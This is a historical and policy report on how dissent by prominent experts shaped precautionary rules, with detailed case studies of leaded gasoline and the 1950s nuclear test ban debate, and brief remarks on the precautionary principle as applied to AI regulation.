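# How dissent by prominent experts affects precautionary rules for new technologies

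## What precautionary norms are and how expert dissent can bear on them

When some experts warn that a new technology may be dangerous and ask for restraint, other experts often oppose them in public. The effect of that opposition on the resulting rules varies widely. In February 1975, about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed on safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms, despite some dissent. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) puts the votes against at about four, two of them from the Nobel laureates James Watson and Joshua Lederberg. Opposition had more effect on the rules for lead in gasoline. From 1925, Robert Kehoe, a physician paid by the lead industry, insisted that nobody should restrict the additive until someone had proved it harmful. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*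 (Nriagu, 1998) credits him with holding off controls for nearly four decades.

Kehoe, a company doctor, apparently succeeded where two laureates failed, so eminence alone can't explain the difference. Whether the success was his also needs checking, because some very large companies were on his side.

### Precautionary norms

A precautionary norm is a rule or shared expectation that restricts an activity before anyone has proved it harmful. It can be an informal promise among colleagues, such as the moratorium, or temporary halt, that biologists voluntarily placed on some of their DNA experiments in 1974. It can be a condition of funding. The day after the Asilomar conference closed, a committee of the US National Institutes of Health made the conference's statement the interim rule for federally supported laboratories. It can be a law, such as the section of the US Clean Air Act under which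 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Or it can be a treaty, such as the 1992 UN climate convention, whose parties agreed not to use scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay.

Whom a dissenter has to persuade depends on the kind of norm. A voluntary halt lasts only while nearly everyone in the field observes it, so one well-known laboratory that carries on can seriously weaken it. A funding condition needs only the funding agency's support, but it does not bind researchers who work without the agency's money. A law has to be passed by legislators and then upheld by judges, while a treaty needs the agreement of governments, any of which can stay out.

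### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

The general idea behind such norms is the precautionary principle, a single name for a family of principles. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) orders them from weak to strong. Under the weak version, uncertainty does not justify inaction. The usual example is the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which governments should not postpone cost-effective measures merely because the science is incomplete when damage might be serious or irreversible. Sunstein, otherwise a critic of the principle, accepts this version as close to a truism, useful mainly against people who want certainty before spending anything. Nearly a fifth of Americans took that position in one 1998 poll on global warming.

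The strong version moves the burden of proof, the duty to produce the evidence. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, written by scientists, officials, lawyers and activists, puts that duty on "the proponent of the activity, rather than the public". Some wordings are far more drastic. Participants at a 1994 conference on European seas declared that even a small doubt about safety should stop an activity if the worst case is serious enough.

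Sunstein also borrows a finer division, into four versions, from the legal scholar Richard Stewart. Under the mildest, uncertainty does not rule out regulation. The second adds a margin of safety below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. The third requires anyone whose activity might do substantial harm to use the best available technology, and the fourth and strictest bans the activity. Neither of the last two applies if the activity's supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk. An expert who cannot defeat a proposed ban outright may still persuade a government to require the best available technology instead.

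How much a dissenting expert has to show often depends on who bears the burden of proof. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) describes two systems that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran at the same time. A pesticide maker had to convince the EPA that its product would do no unreasonable harm before selling it, so doubt kept the product off the market. For chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA had to prove "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict anything, so doubt left them on sale. Under the second kind of rule, an expert who opposes a restriction need only show that the evidence has gaps, which it nearly always does. Nriagu saw this as the strength of Kehoe's position, because information is imperfect and someone can always find uncertainty in a study. Touart, a New York hospital doctor, proposed the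 reverse rule in 1925, that sellers should withhold leaded gasoline until someone showed conclusively that it was not poisonous. Taken literally, his rule is about as hard to satisfy as one that requires conclusive proof of harm.

Courts can partly shift the burden of proof. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court upheld the EPA's limits on lead in gasoline. The majority wrote that under a precautionary statute they "will not demand rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect". The EPA could draw conclusions from suspected relationships and imperfect data, though not from "hunches or wild guesses". According to a comment in the Environmental Law Reporter, the dissenting judges refused to distinguish risks from facts, or potential harm from actual harm, an approach that leaves an agency little room to act early.

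### The objection that precautions are risky too

Sunstein objects that the strong version gives no guidance. Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk to health or the environment, so a rule against risky steps forbids every option and is, in his words, "literally paralyzing". He argues that people think it gives advice only because they look at one danger at a time, usually a vivid or unfamiliar one, and overlook the benefits they give up and the hazards of the remedy.

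For example, the petroleum industry replaced lead with an additive called MTBE, which also cut smog. McGarity recounts in *MTBE* that by the end of the 1990s it had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater across the United States. This example supports Sunstein less than it seems to, though. McGarity identifies five points at which the EPA or Congress could have prevented the crisis or made it much smaller, so his complaint is that they took too little precaution over the substitute. Congress had also anticipated the problem in the Clean Air Act, which required the EPA to find, before prohibiting an additive, that the ban would not lead to a substitute that was as bad or worse. The *Ethyl* judges observed that this requirement did not apply on its face, because the EPA was only limiting lead.

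Sachs replies that Sunstein attacks a caricature of the precautionary principle. The version Sachs defends covers only serious threats. It puts an activity on hold by default until its proponent meets a standard that legislators have set beforehand. That standard may even be a cost-benefit test, and it doesn't require proof of zero risk. New drugs reach the American market this way, and permits for power plants and hazardous-waste sites work the same way, without visible paralysis.

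This seems right but incomplete. Drug approval works because Congress has already settled which products need approval and what kind of evidence is enough. With a new technology, no one has yet settled whether the threat is serious or what evidence would be enough to lift the hold. Sachs leaves these questions to legislation, and legislators ask experts, who may not agree.

Sunstein later allowed for a narrower version in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), which considers situations where nobody can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes. One rule for such situations is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in which option A brings either $100 or a bullet and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. A chooser with no idea of the odds has good reason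 to take B. Gardiner, building on John Rawls, limits the rule to cases where the chooser has no reliable probabilities and cares little for the extra gain, the worst case is one that people can hardly accept, and the threat is realistic. Sunstein names AI as a possible application, but he warns that maximin is a mistake when avoiding the worst case means giving up very large benefits.

Others apply the idea to AI with fewer reservations. An article in Lawfare presents AI as a prime example of a technology that calls for a maximin strategy. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) go further in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They argue that precaution is already a general principle of international law, and that this principle and the human right to life together give states a duty to regulate AI. The two obvious ways for an expert to resist Gardiner's reasoning are to deny that the catastrophe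 is realistic or to insist that the benefits are enormous.

### Kinds of dissent

Expert dissent means public opposition to a precautionary measure by people with recognised standing in the relevant science. Some dissenters argue that the danger does not exist or is much smaller than others fear. At Asilomar, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson presented evidence that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, a gut bacterium, was unlikely to pass small rings of DNA to other gut bacteria.

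Other dissenters accept that there may be a danger but object to the proposed remedy. Lederberg worried about recommendations "crystallizing into legislation". According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015), he and Watson warned that regulating risks nobody could quantify in advance might bring police into the laboratory.

Other dissenters think the rule does not go far enough. Andrew Lewis, who worked on animal viruses, alone filed a minority report, asking that experiments with the viruses' DNA wait for safer carriers. A group of biologists writing as Science for the People wanted the halt to continue until the public had a say.

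Evidence can eventually settle a dispute about the size of a danger, but it can't settle in the same way how much freedom of research to give up for a given gain in safety. The three positions would also lead to different changes in a rule, which a head count does not show. For example, the geneticist Stanley Cohen was one of the few who voted against the Asilomar statement, protesting that he could not support a text without seeing its wording.

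Manufactured doubt is dissent that somebody organises or pays for in order to delay regulation. It is harder to tell from sincere disagreement in practice than in theory, as the case of Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, shows. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, report that Hayhurst supplied an unsigned editorial to the *American Journal of Public Health* declaring leaded gasoline completely safe. Few people knew that he was also a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive.

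A week before the government's 1925 conference on the additive, Hayhurst wrote privately to the US Public Health Service that he could "quite agree" with a scientist there who wanted the public to stop using lead, but he feared that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions". He thought the danger might well be real but the remedy too restrictive, a view people can hold in good faith, yet he said in public that there was no danger.

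The philosopher Miller discusses a proposal by the historian Naomi Oreskes to judge dissent partly by motive. Under it, dissent is inappropriate if the dissenters act in bad faith and the consensus would cost them or their sponsors money. Miller also cites a reply by the philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, who argue that scientists do research for many reasons and that bad faith is hard to judge. Oreskes concedes that industry-funded science can be valid. The contracts and private letters that would help officials judge motive may not surface for decades. Until they do, officials see a person with credentials making a technical argument, and they have to answer that argument regardless of who funded it.

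### What dissent did, and how to tell

A proposed measure that experts oppose can be *blocked* (it never takes effect), *delayed* (it takes effect later than it otherwise would have), *narrowed* (it takes effect with a smaller scope or weaker terms), or *unaffected* (it goes through much as its supporters proposed). Which word applies depends on the measure and on when it is judged. An observer in 1930 would have called controls on leaded gasoline blocked, but after the 1976 court ruling they look delayed by fifty years.

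None of these words establishes that dissent was the cause. Experts who oppose a precaution are usually joined by companies with money at stake or politicians with their own reasons, and these opponents might have won without any scientist's support. For example, Nriagu credits Kehoe with forestalling controls for nearly four decades, but also calls the outcome of the 1925 discussions "preordained", given the investments of General Motors, Standard Oil and Ethyl and the period's faith in industrial progress. If the outcome was preordained, Kehoe's speech did not decide it. Perhaps the companies decided the outcome in 1925 and Kehoe's standing kept it from being reversed afterwards. Those are claims about different decisions, and each needs its own evidence.

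A tracing test puts three questions to each case:

- Did the decision-makers know of the dissent?
- Did they rely on it?
- Would they probably have decided otherwise without it?

Minutes, letters and testimony can usually show who knew what. It is harder to establish whether officials relied on a scientist's view, because they may cite it to justify a decision they had already made. A draft that changed after the scientist spoke is better evidence of reliance than a mention in the official reasons. No one can know for certain what would have happened without the dissent. The best available evidence comes from comparisons, such as with a country that heard the same experts and acted differently, or between decisions made before and after a dissenter lost influence while the commercial interests stayed the same.

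The dissenters failed to stop the Asilomar rules, but some of their doubts were sound. By 1977 biologists had dismissed the fear that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* might turn into a dangerous gut pathogen.

### The six cases

This report examines these questions through six historical cases. Leaded gasoline is the longest, and for decades one industry-funded laboratory produced most of the data. Physicists disagreed with one another over the nuclear test ban, a treaty between military rivals. In recombinant DNA research, scientists restricted their own work, first by agreement and then as a condition of funding, while a proposed federal law failed. Governments signed the ozone treaty while scientists still disagreed. For climate change, the report follows a small group of dissenters over four decades of policy. Experts remain divided over gain-of-function research, which gives microbes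 new abilities such as spreading more easily, and the rule governing it keeps changing.

All six cases became famous, so they can show how dissent works but are a poor guide to how often it succeeds. If a single respected expert had blocked a precaution in committee before any journalist heard of it, historians would have little evidence to find.

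## Leaded gasoline: an industry scientist and the burden of proof, 1921–2021

A gasoline engine gets more work out of its fuel if it compresses the mixture of fuel and air more tightly before the spark. Around 1920 engineers could raise the compression only slightly, because ordinary gasoline under high pressure burned in violent bursts that drivers heard as a knock and that could damage the engine. Researchers at General Motors under Charles Kettering, including the chemist Thomas Midgley, tried one additive after another. Iodine stopped the knock at about 3 percent of the fuel and aniline at about 2 percent. In 1921 they found that tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, worked at roughly one part in 1,300. The burnt lead fouled the spark plugs, so they added a bromine compound that made the lead leave with the exhaust.

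The treated fuel went on sale as "ethyl" gasoline in Dayton, Ohio, in February 1923. Men who handled the concentrated additive, which passes through the skin and lungs and damages the brain, soon fell ill. In October 1924 five workers at Standard Oil's plant at Bayway, New Jersey, died within days of one another, some after hallucinating. Needleman and Gee count another 35 workers there with severe neurological symptoms. Most estimates of the deaths at the three plants that made or blended the additive range from 11 to 15.

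New York City banned leaded gasoline in every form. Needleman and Gee write that New York State did too, but the state's health commissioner said in 1925 that the state had banned only the concentrate and allowed the diluted fuel under restrictions. On 5 May 1925, after some 300 million gallons had been sold, the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation voluntarily suspended distribution, which it could resume whenever it liked.

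### The conference of 20 May 1925

Two weeks later the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, held a one-day conference in Washington with manufacturers, scientists, health officials and labour representatives. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records it verbatim. Cumming told the participants at the start that no federal law would let his service restrict the additive even if they found it harmful. They could give advice, which states and cities could act on.

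Almost everyone accepted that factories could make the compound reasonably safely with good ventilation and strict supervision, but they disagreed about the exhaust. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, calculated from his own measurements of street air that a man on a busy street would breathe in about half a milligram of lead in ten hours. He cited an estimate that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning in time. Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that if all American gasoline contained the additive, cars would release about 50,000 tons of lead a year. He was not certain that this would poison anyone, but he wanted proof of safety before sales resumed.

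Alice Hamilton, also of Harvard and a leading authority on industrial poisons, said she knew of no lead trade that had been made entirely safe, even inside a supervised factory, and asked how anyone could then control lead across the whole country. She also refused to believe that lead was the only cure for knock. She recalled that during the war, when Britain badly needed fighter planes, British chemists had replaced a poisonous solvent in the planes' varnish after 12 deaths.

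Kehoe, still a young physician in Cincinnati, presented the industry's medical evidence, which he admitted was weak. He had painted leaded gasoline on guinea pigs and compared them with untreated ones, but dust from returned cans of the additive had got into the room, and both groups absorbed lead. Both of his untreated monkeys had died, one of pneumonia and one after escaping. He had also found lead in the excreta of men in Columbus, Ohio, where he said nobody had ever sold leaded gasoline. Aub replied that normal people in New England had none in theirs. David Edsall, dean of Harvard's School of Public Health, said that something must have gone wrong technically and that the conference would have to disregard the results.

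Kehoe's argument about procedure was more successful. He promised that if anyone showed an actual danger to the public, the company would stop distribution "from that moment". Until then, he said, nobody should throw such a useful material "into the discard on the basis of opinions". Frank Howard, speaking for the companies, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that might make a gallon of gasoline go 50 percent further.

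Several public health officials started from a similar position. Haven Emerson, professor of public health at Columbia, opened by saying that officials could not justify action until the laboratory and clinical findings were reasonably conclusive, though he also wanted manufacturers to prove new chemicals harmless in future. Detroit's health commissioner had questioned 170 men who handled the fuel and found no illness that he could trace to it. Emery Hayhurst, Ethyl's undisclosed consultant, said that 11 Ohio cities had received no reports of harm. Henderson answered that not one good physician in a thousand would recognise a slight case of this poisoning, so the lack of reports meant little. He was surely right, but his argument then depended on a harm that few doctors could detect.

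The closing resolution shows how much the critics achieved. The first draft asked the Surgeon General to appoint a committee of experts and asked for distribution to stop until the committee reported. A Pennsylvania official moved to delete the request to stop distribution. Howard said the companies were inclined to agree that sales should not resume yet, but would "object most strenuously to this conference taking such action". The final text, which passed unanimously, praised the wisdom of the company's own decision to suspend sales temporarily. The participants also agreed that only public money should pay for the investigation.

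### The committee's study

The committee had seven members, including Edsall, and about seven months. Its method appears in the U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926). Government doctors examined 252 men, most of them in and around Dayton and Cincinnati, where some customers still had stocks of the additive:

- 36 drivers whose cars used ordinary gasoline, and 77 whose cars used leaded;
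- 21 garage workers and fuel handlers who worked with ordinary gasoline, and 57 who worked with leaded;
- 61 men from two factories with a known lead-dust hazard, included to check that the tests could detect lead at all.

The doctors measured lead in the men's faeces and looked for stippled red blood cells, a sign of lead absorption. The doctors, except the one who took the work histories, did not know which group each man was in, a careful practice for the time.

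The two groups of drivers were practically the same, with definite stippling in about 12 percent of each. Garage workers who handled leaded fuel had somewhat more stored lead than those who did not, but the doctors found no symptoms they could attribute to it. Over 90 percent of the men in the dusty factories had stippled cells. The committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, provided regulations controlled its distribution and use.

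Its members acknowledged that they had studied a small number of people, exposed for about two years, and that lead poisoning can take much longer to develop. They warned that wide use might create very different conditions, and that even slight storage of lead in the body might eventually cause poisoning or less obvious chronic disease in susceptible people. They wrote that the investigation must not lapse and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue it.

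They did not mention two other weaknesses. All the subjects were working men, so the study provided no evidence about children. The drivers in the comparison group worked for the city of Dayton, where leaded gasoline had been on sale longer than anywhere else, and they breathed much the same street air as the drivers they were compared with. The design could show whether driving a leaded car added to a man's exposure, but it was poorly suited to measuring how leaded exhaust affected a whole town.

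A second conference adopted the report unanimously on 19 January 1926. That removed the stated reason for the suspension, and sales resumed that year. Within a few years nearly all American gasoline contained lead.

### The Kehoe rule

Kehoe's demand for proof became a working procedure that the historian Alan Loeb named the Kehoe rule. Under this rule, a product stays on sale, and the company promises to withdraw it if anyone demonstrates actual harm. Nriagu, drawing on Loeb, explains that this suited Ethyl whether or not its fuel was harmful. The company would be vindicated if the fuel was harmless, and otherwise could keep selling it for the many years that proof would take, while the public bore the risk.

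Such a rule might still have worked if somebody independent had been looking for the harm. The committee had asked for public money for that research, but the Public Health Service declined to pay. According to *A Study of the Health Hazards* (Kehoe, Thamann and colleagues, 1928), the reasoning was that since the government had found no immediate danger, the industry should pay for further work under the Service's supervision. Ethyl paid for the study. In the laboratory's own history, *The House That Robert A. Kehoe Built*, Campbell (1966) wrongly writes that the committee itself recommended further research at the industry's expense.

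The 1928 study had real safeguards. Kehoe's team planned it with government officials and gave them all the original data, and the doctors who examined the men did not know their work histories. But the study also shows a problem with waiting for proof: as more people use a product, it becomes harder to find unexposed people to compare them with. Two years after sales resumed, the team found it practically impossible to find garage mechanics who had certainly never worked on cars that ran on leaded fuel, so they had to reuse figures from 1926.

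Industry money kept the arrangement in place. Ethyl, du Pont and the refrigerator maker Frigidaire gave $130,000 to build and equip a laboratory for Kehoe, which opened at the University of Cincinnati in 1930. Nriagu reports that the lead industry paid Kehoe's salary, apart from one dollar a year from the university. Kehoe was also Ethyl's medical director. He wrote that his laboratory was the only source of new information on safe levels of lead, and he seems to have been nearly right. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, estimates that for about 50 years industry provided almost all American funding for lead research, and that most of it went to Kehoe. Needleman was a party to the dispute, but Kehoe's own claim about his laboratory supports the estimate.

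### Natural lead and typical lead

Kehoe kept finding lead in people who had no contact with leaded gasoline, and this finding, which Edsall had dismissed in 1925, became central to his research. He was right about this and the Harvard experts were wrong, at least about Americans in general. The 1926 committee had found small amounts of lead in the Public Health Service's own laboratory staff. Kehoe then went to a farming village outside Mexico City and found lead there too.

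Kehoe inferred that lead was a normal part of the human body, that people had always taken it in from soil and food, and that the body could get rid of it. He thought harm began only above a threshold of about 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. Most people were far below that, so he concluded that the lead from cars did not matter. The argument was respectable and rested on a real observation, but it wrongly assumed that people without leaded gasoline were not exposed to pollution. The Mexican villagers cooked in and ate from lead-glazed pottery, and Kehoe knew it contained lead.

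Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to the question by accident when he measured lead isotopes to find the age of the Earth and kept finding far more lead in his samples than theory allowed. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified chemicals, and found that ordinary laboratories were too contaminated to give useful baselines. In a 1965 article he distinguished the *typical* level of lead, which most people now have, from the *natural* level they would have had without mining, smelting and leaded fuel. Kehoe had treated the two as the same. Patterson put the typical amount in a modern body at about 100 times the natural amount. Some of this was inference, and Needleman describes the article as a mixture of findings and speculation, but Patterson's later work on Greenland ice and ancient bones supported the main claim.

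Kehoe refereed the article and recommended publication, so that Patterson could "speak in such a way as to display these faults". The two men testified a week apart before a Senate subcommittee in 1966. Kehoe said there was not the slightest evidence that motorists or traffic policemen were absorbing more lead than in 1937. Asked whether other doctors shared his certainty, he said he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive". Patterson said that natural processes moved about 10,000 tons of lead a year, while industry moved millions. He said city dwellers had about 0.17 parts per million of lead in their blood, compared with 0.11 for people outside cities. The city figure is about 17 micrograms per decilitre, well under Kehoe's threshold.

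By Patterson's account, men from Ethyl responded to his challenge by offering him research money, and after he refused, he lost a contract with the Public Health Service and another with the American Petroleum Institute. When the National Research Council assembled a panel on airborne lead in 1970, it left him out and named Kehoe a consultant.

Patterson had shown that typical lead levels were not natural, but not that they were harmful. Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist, supplied much of the evidence of harm. Blood shows mainly recent exposure, but teeth store lead for years, so Needleman collected the baby teeth of schoolchildren in two towns near Boston. In a study published in 1979, he compared 58 children whose teeth had high levels of lead with 100 whose teeth had low levels. None of them had been diagnosed with lead poisoning. The high-lead group scored more than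 four points lower on an IQ test, and the gap remained after he allowed for differences between the families. Among all 2,146 children whose teeth he analysed, teachers reported more distractible and disorganised behaviour in those with higher lead levels.

A single study of this kind cannot prove causation, and critics attacked Needleman's statistics. In 1991 two psychologists who had worked for the defence in a lead-pollution lawsuit accused him of misconduct, but a university hearing cleared him. Studies that followed children from birth in several countries later found the same association. Needleman and Gee now say damage occurs at 5 micrograms per decilitre and lower, with no apparent safe level for a child's developing brain. If that is right, Kehoe's threshold was at least 16 times too high for children.

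### The end of leaded gasoline

In 1973 the EPA ordered a gradual reduction of lead in gasoline, and the *Ethyl* judges upheld the order in 1976. Nriagu estimates that cars in the United States were releasing more than 270,000 tons of lead a year in the early 1970s, over five times the amount Aub had feared.

Blood lead levels then fell quickly. In the national health survey, the average fell from 14.6 micrograms per decilitre in early 1976 to 9.2 in early 1980, closely following the fall in the lead sold in gasoline. In 1985 the EPA cut the amount of lead allowed in gasoline by about 90 percent, to 0.1 grams a gallon from January 1986. Between the surveys of 1976–1980 and 1988–1991, average blood lead dropped from 12.8 to 2.8 micrograms per decilitre. Gasoline probably accounts for most of this drop, but not all of it, because food companies were also giving up lead solder in cans.

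The United States banned leaded fuel for road vehicles starting in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021. Some racing and off-road vehicles still use it, as do small aircraft with piston engines. In 2023 the EPA formally found that lead from these aircraft endangers public health.

### Was there an alternative?

The industry said for decades that lead had no substitute. Campbell claims that 40 years of searching had turned up no additive that was both less toxic than lead and as effective. That may be true of additives that work in tiny quantities, but other fuels could also prevent knock. Kettering told the 1925 conference that alcohols and benzol, a product of coal, allowed high compression. Howard mentioned that in 1923 benzol blends made up 70 percent of the gasoline used in Baltimore. According to *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl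 lead*, neither Kettering nor others at General Motors believed that lead was the only option.

These alternatives had drawbacks. An effective blend needed about 40 percent benzol, which is itself poisonous. Needleman and Gee report that experts judged alcohol equally effective and cleaner, but that it was likely to be much less profitable. Lead was hardest to replace in aircraft. A Navy officer said in 1925 that leaded fuel was the only satisfactory fuel his service had, and aviation still accounts for most of the remaining use. For ordinary cars, lead was the cheaper and more convenient choice, but the companies presented it as a necessity.

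### What Kehoe's opposition changed

The tracing test gives different results for 1926 and for the decades after it. The committee certainly knew of Kehoe's views, but it relied very little on his evidence. It judged his studies insufficient for conclusions and collected its own data. It adopted something like his standard when it asked whether there were good grounds for a ban, but public health officials with no obligations to Ethyl had done the same. No federal agency could have enforced a ban, and three of the largest companies in the country wanted to sell the fuel. Sales would very probably have resumed without him. To that extent, Nriagu seems right that money and faith in progress settled the matter in advance, although the companies did stop selling for a time and would have found it hard to ignore a finding of clear harm in Ohio.

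Kehoe had more influence after 1926 because officials left the follow-up research to his laboratory and then depended on its findings. In 1959 the Public Health Service accepted Ethyl's request to raise the maximum amount of lead in gasoline by a third, while its advisers regretted that the Service had never done the research recommended in 1926. With independent evidence, officials might well have refused the request.

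It is harder to say how much sooner restrictions would have come. European governments had begun to restrict lead paint decades before the United States did, yet they too accepted leaded gasoline, which suggests that its commercial appeal was enough to win acceptance in many places. But Kehoe's work also circulated abroad, so Europe doesn't show what would have happened without him. The period after he lost influence doesn't show this either, because the companies' interests changed at about the same time. General Motors and Standard Oil sold Ethyl in 1962. From the 1975 model year, most new American cars had catalytic converters to clean their exhaust, and lead ruins these. General Motors, the largest carmaker and one of lead's most powerful backers, therefore came to need unleaded fuel during the years when Patterson and Needleman won the scientific argument.

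Kehoe helped keep Americans from learning how leaded gasoline affected them, though he probably did not determine whether they used it. The 1926 decision most likely to have prolonged its use was probably the one to let Ethyl pay for the follow-up research.

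## The nuclear test ban: physicists against physicists, 1954–1963

The scientists who fought over nuclear testing in the 1950s were more evenly matched than those who fought over lead. Each side included Nobel laureates and people who had worked on the bombs, and both argued their case to the President in person. The proposed ban on test explosions made sense only if the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all kept to it. Opponents could therefore argue that the Soviet Union might break the ban unnoticed, an argument Kehoe never had. If they persuaded officials of this, they did not need to show that testing was safe. Some people now similarly doubt that China would keep to an AI slowdown.

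### Fallout and Pauling's petition

On 1 March 1954, the United States set off a hydrogen bomb called Bravo in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected an explosion equal to 8 million tons of TNT (8 megatons) and got 15. According to the National Security Archive (2003), radioactive debris, or fallout, covered about 5,000 square miles thickly enough to endanger life. Some of it landed on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the crew later died.

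The three nuclear powers held 231 tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. Fallout from large explosions travels around the world and contains strontium-90, which the body treats like calcium and stores in bone. People far from any test site therefore began to worry about their food. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that made the weapons, denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, although its internal studies had raised questions about strontium-90.

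In the spring of 1957 the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Linus Pauling asked thousands of American scientists to sign an appeal against nuclear testing. More than 2,000 agreed within ten days, according to the National Library of Medicine. In January 1958 he took a worldwide version with 9,235 signatures to the United Nations. The signers asked governments to agree at once to end all nuclear tests. One of them, the Harvard biologist Kenneth Thimann, told The Harvard Crimson that any breach "could be readily observed", which was much too optimistic for underground tests.

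In November 1958, Pauling estimated that each year of testing would kill about 15,000 people then living, through leukaemia, bone cancer and other diseases (Suffolk University, *Dr. Linus Pauling, November 16, 1958*, 2009). He thought a single large test would also cause the deaths of 15,000 unborn children. Eisenhower complained about scientists who seemed "out of their own field of competence". The physicists who advised him to keep testing were also outside their field when it came to the health effects of radiation.

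### The case for more tests

The best known of these physicists were Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, and Ernest Lawrence, a Nobel laureate at Berkeley. They had founded the Livermore weapons laboratory in California.

Teller held that the danger from fallout was tiny. In a 1958 book, he and physicist Albert Latter compared it with the danger of being an ounce overweight. Some officials went further. In a memorandum attached to Gordon Gray's *Note From Gray to Goodpaster* (1958), General Andrew Goodpaster, Eisenhower's staff secretary, wrote that the latest findings put the products of testing below the threshold for genetic effects. Kehoe had made the same kind of claim about lead.

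In 2001 a US government study tentatively concluded that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. The managers of the test programme had denied that it caused any. In a population of more than 150 million, 11,000 deaths is a small risk for each person, as Teller said, but it is still a large number of deaths.

Teller and Lawrence also argued that testing would make nuclear weapons less harmful to bystanders. A hydrogen bomb gets part of its energy from splitting heavy atoms, which produces most of the fallout, and part from fusing light ones, which produces much less. They wanted to develop "clean" weapons that relied almost entirely on fusion. On this view, a ban would leave the world with dirty bombs, so people who feared fallout ought to support more tests.

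Their last argument was that the Soviet Union could overtake the United States by testing in secret while the United States kept its word. Teller thought a halt would hurt the United States in any case.

### The meeting of 24 June 1957

Lewis Strauss, the AEC chairman and a firm supporter of testing, brought Teller, Lawrence and their Livermore colleague Mark Mills to the White House on 24 June 1957. The meeting lasted 40 minutes, according to *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, the source notes to Gregg Herken's history *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. Eisenhower liked the idea of clean weapons so much that he suggested sharing them with "the other fellow". Outside the Oval Office, Teller asked Goodpaster to tell the president that sharing them would not be a good idea.

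The visit immediately changed what Eisenhower said in public. Two days later he told reporters the country would have "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years. On 3 July he said he intended to invite other nations to see how far American scientists had reduced fallout. The AEC began planning such a test, according to its report *Demonstration Shot for Operation Hardtack*.

Other weapons scientists knew that an absolutely clean bomb was far off, and none was ever built. Herbert York, Livermore's director, calculated that a clean weapon would weigh three to five times as much as an ordinary one, and the designs due for testing in 1958 were much too large for the planned missiles. Hans Bethe, a Cornell physicist who had also worked on the bomb, made a more basic objection in *Memorandum From Bethe to Killian*: the military mainly wanted clean weapons for explosions at ground level, where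 neutrons from even a perfectly clean bomb would make the soil radioactive and create fallout.

The meeting's effect on policy is less certain. In October 1957 Isidor Rabi, another Nobel laureate, told Eisenhower that accepting the views of Teller and Lawrence had been "a great mistake". The minutes, which the State Department's Office of the Historian published as *Memorandum of a Conference With the President, White House, Washington* (1957), also record Eisenhower's answer. He said he had seen the two men because a congressional committee asked him to, and he thought they were eminent in their field. Everyone present agreed. He also recalled that the administration had rejected a proposal by his disarmament adviser, Harold Stassen, for an early halt to testing. Rabi evidently believed that the physicists had influenced the President, but he was their opponent, and Strauss and the Pentagon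 had been against a halt all along. At most, the visit probably made Eisenhower firmer in a refusal he would have made anyway.

That refusal lasted little more than a year. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Eisenhower responded by giving scientists a larger role in the White House. His new science adviser, James Killian, and a committee that included Rabi and Bethe gave him technical advice from outside the AEC. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests, which put heavy pressure on Washington to do the same.

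### What seismographs could detect

Before agreeing to a ban, the governments wanted to know whether they could check that everyone was obeying it. Explosions in the air are fairly easy to detect, because they send out sound waves and radio pulses and scatter radioactive dust that aircraft can collect. An underground explosion may produce only a tremor. Seismologists can sometimes tell this tremor from an earthquake by the ground's first movement, because an explosion pushes outward in every direction, while an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. If the tremor is small, background noise hides this first movement.

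Bethe chaired a government panel that studied the problem in March 1958. According to the Office of the Historian's *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*, the Soviet Union and China had about 2,500 earth tremors a year above a certain size, which is still secret. A network of stations inside the Soviet Union could identify 88 percent of them as earthquakes, leaving about 300 that might be bombs. Above a larger size, only about 35 a year would remain in doubt. To settle those cases, inspectors would have to visit the site and drill for radioactive material.

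That summer, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva as the Conference of Experts. They concluded that about 170 control posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Lawrence, a member of the American delegation, surprised Bethe by being willing to accept a ban. He fell ill during the conference and died in August. On 22 August, the day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. Strauss had protested two days earlier, and Eisenhower told him that the AEC's position would lead only to an endless arms race.

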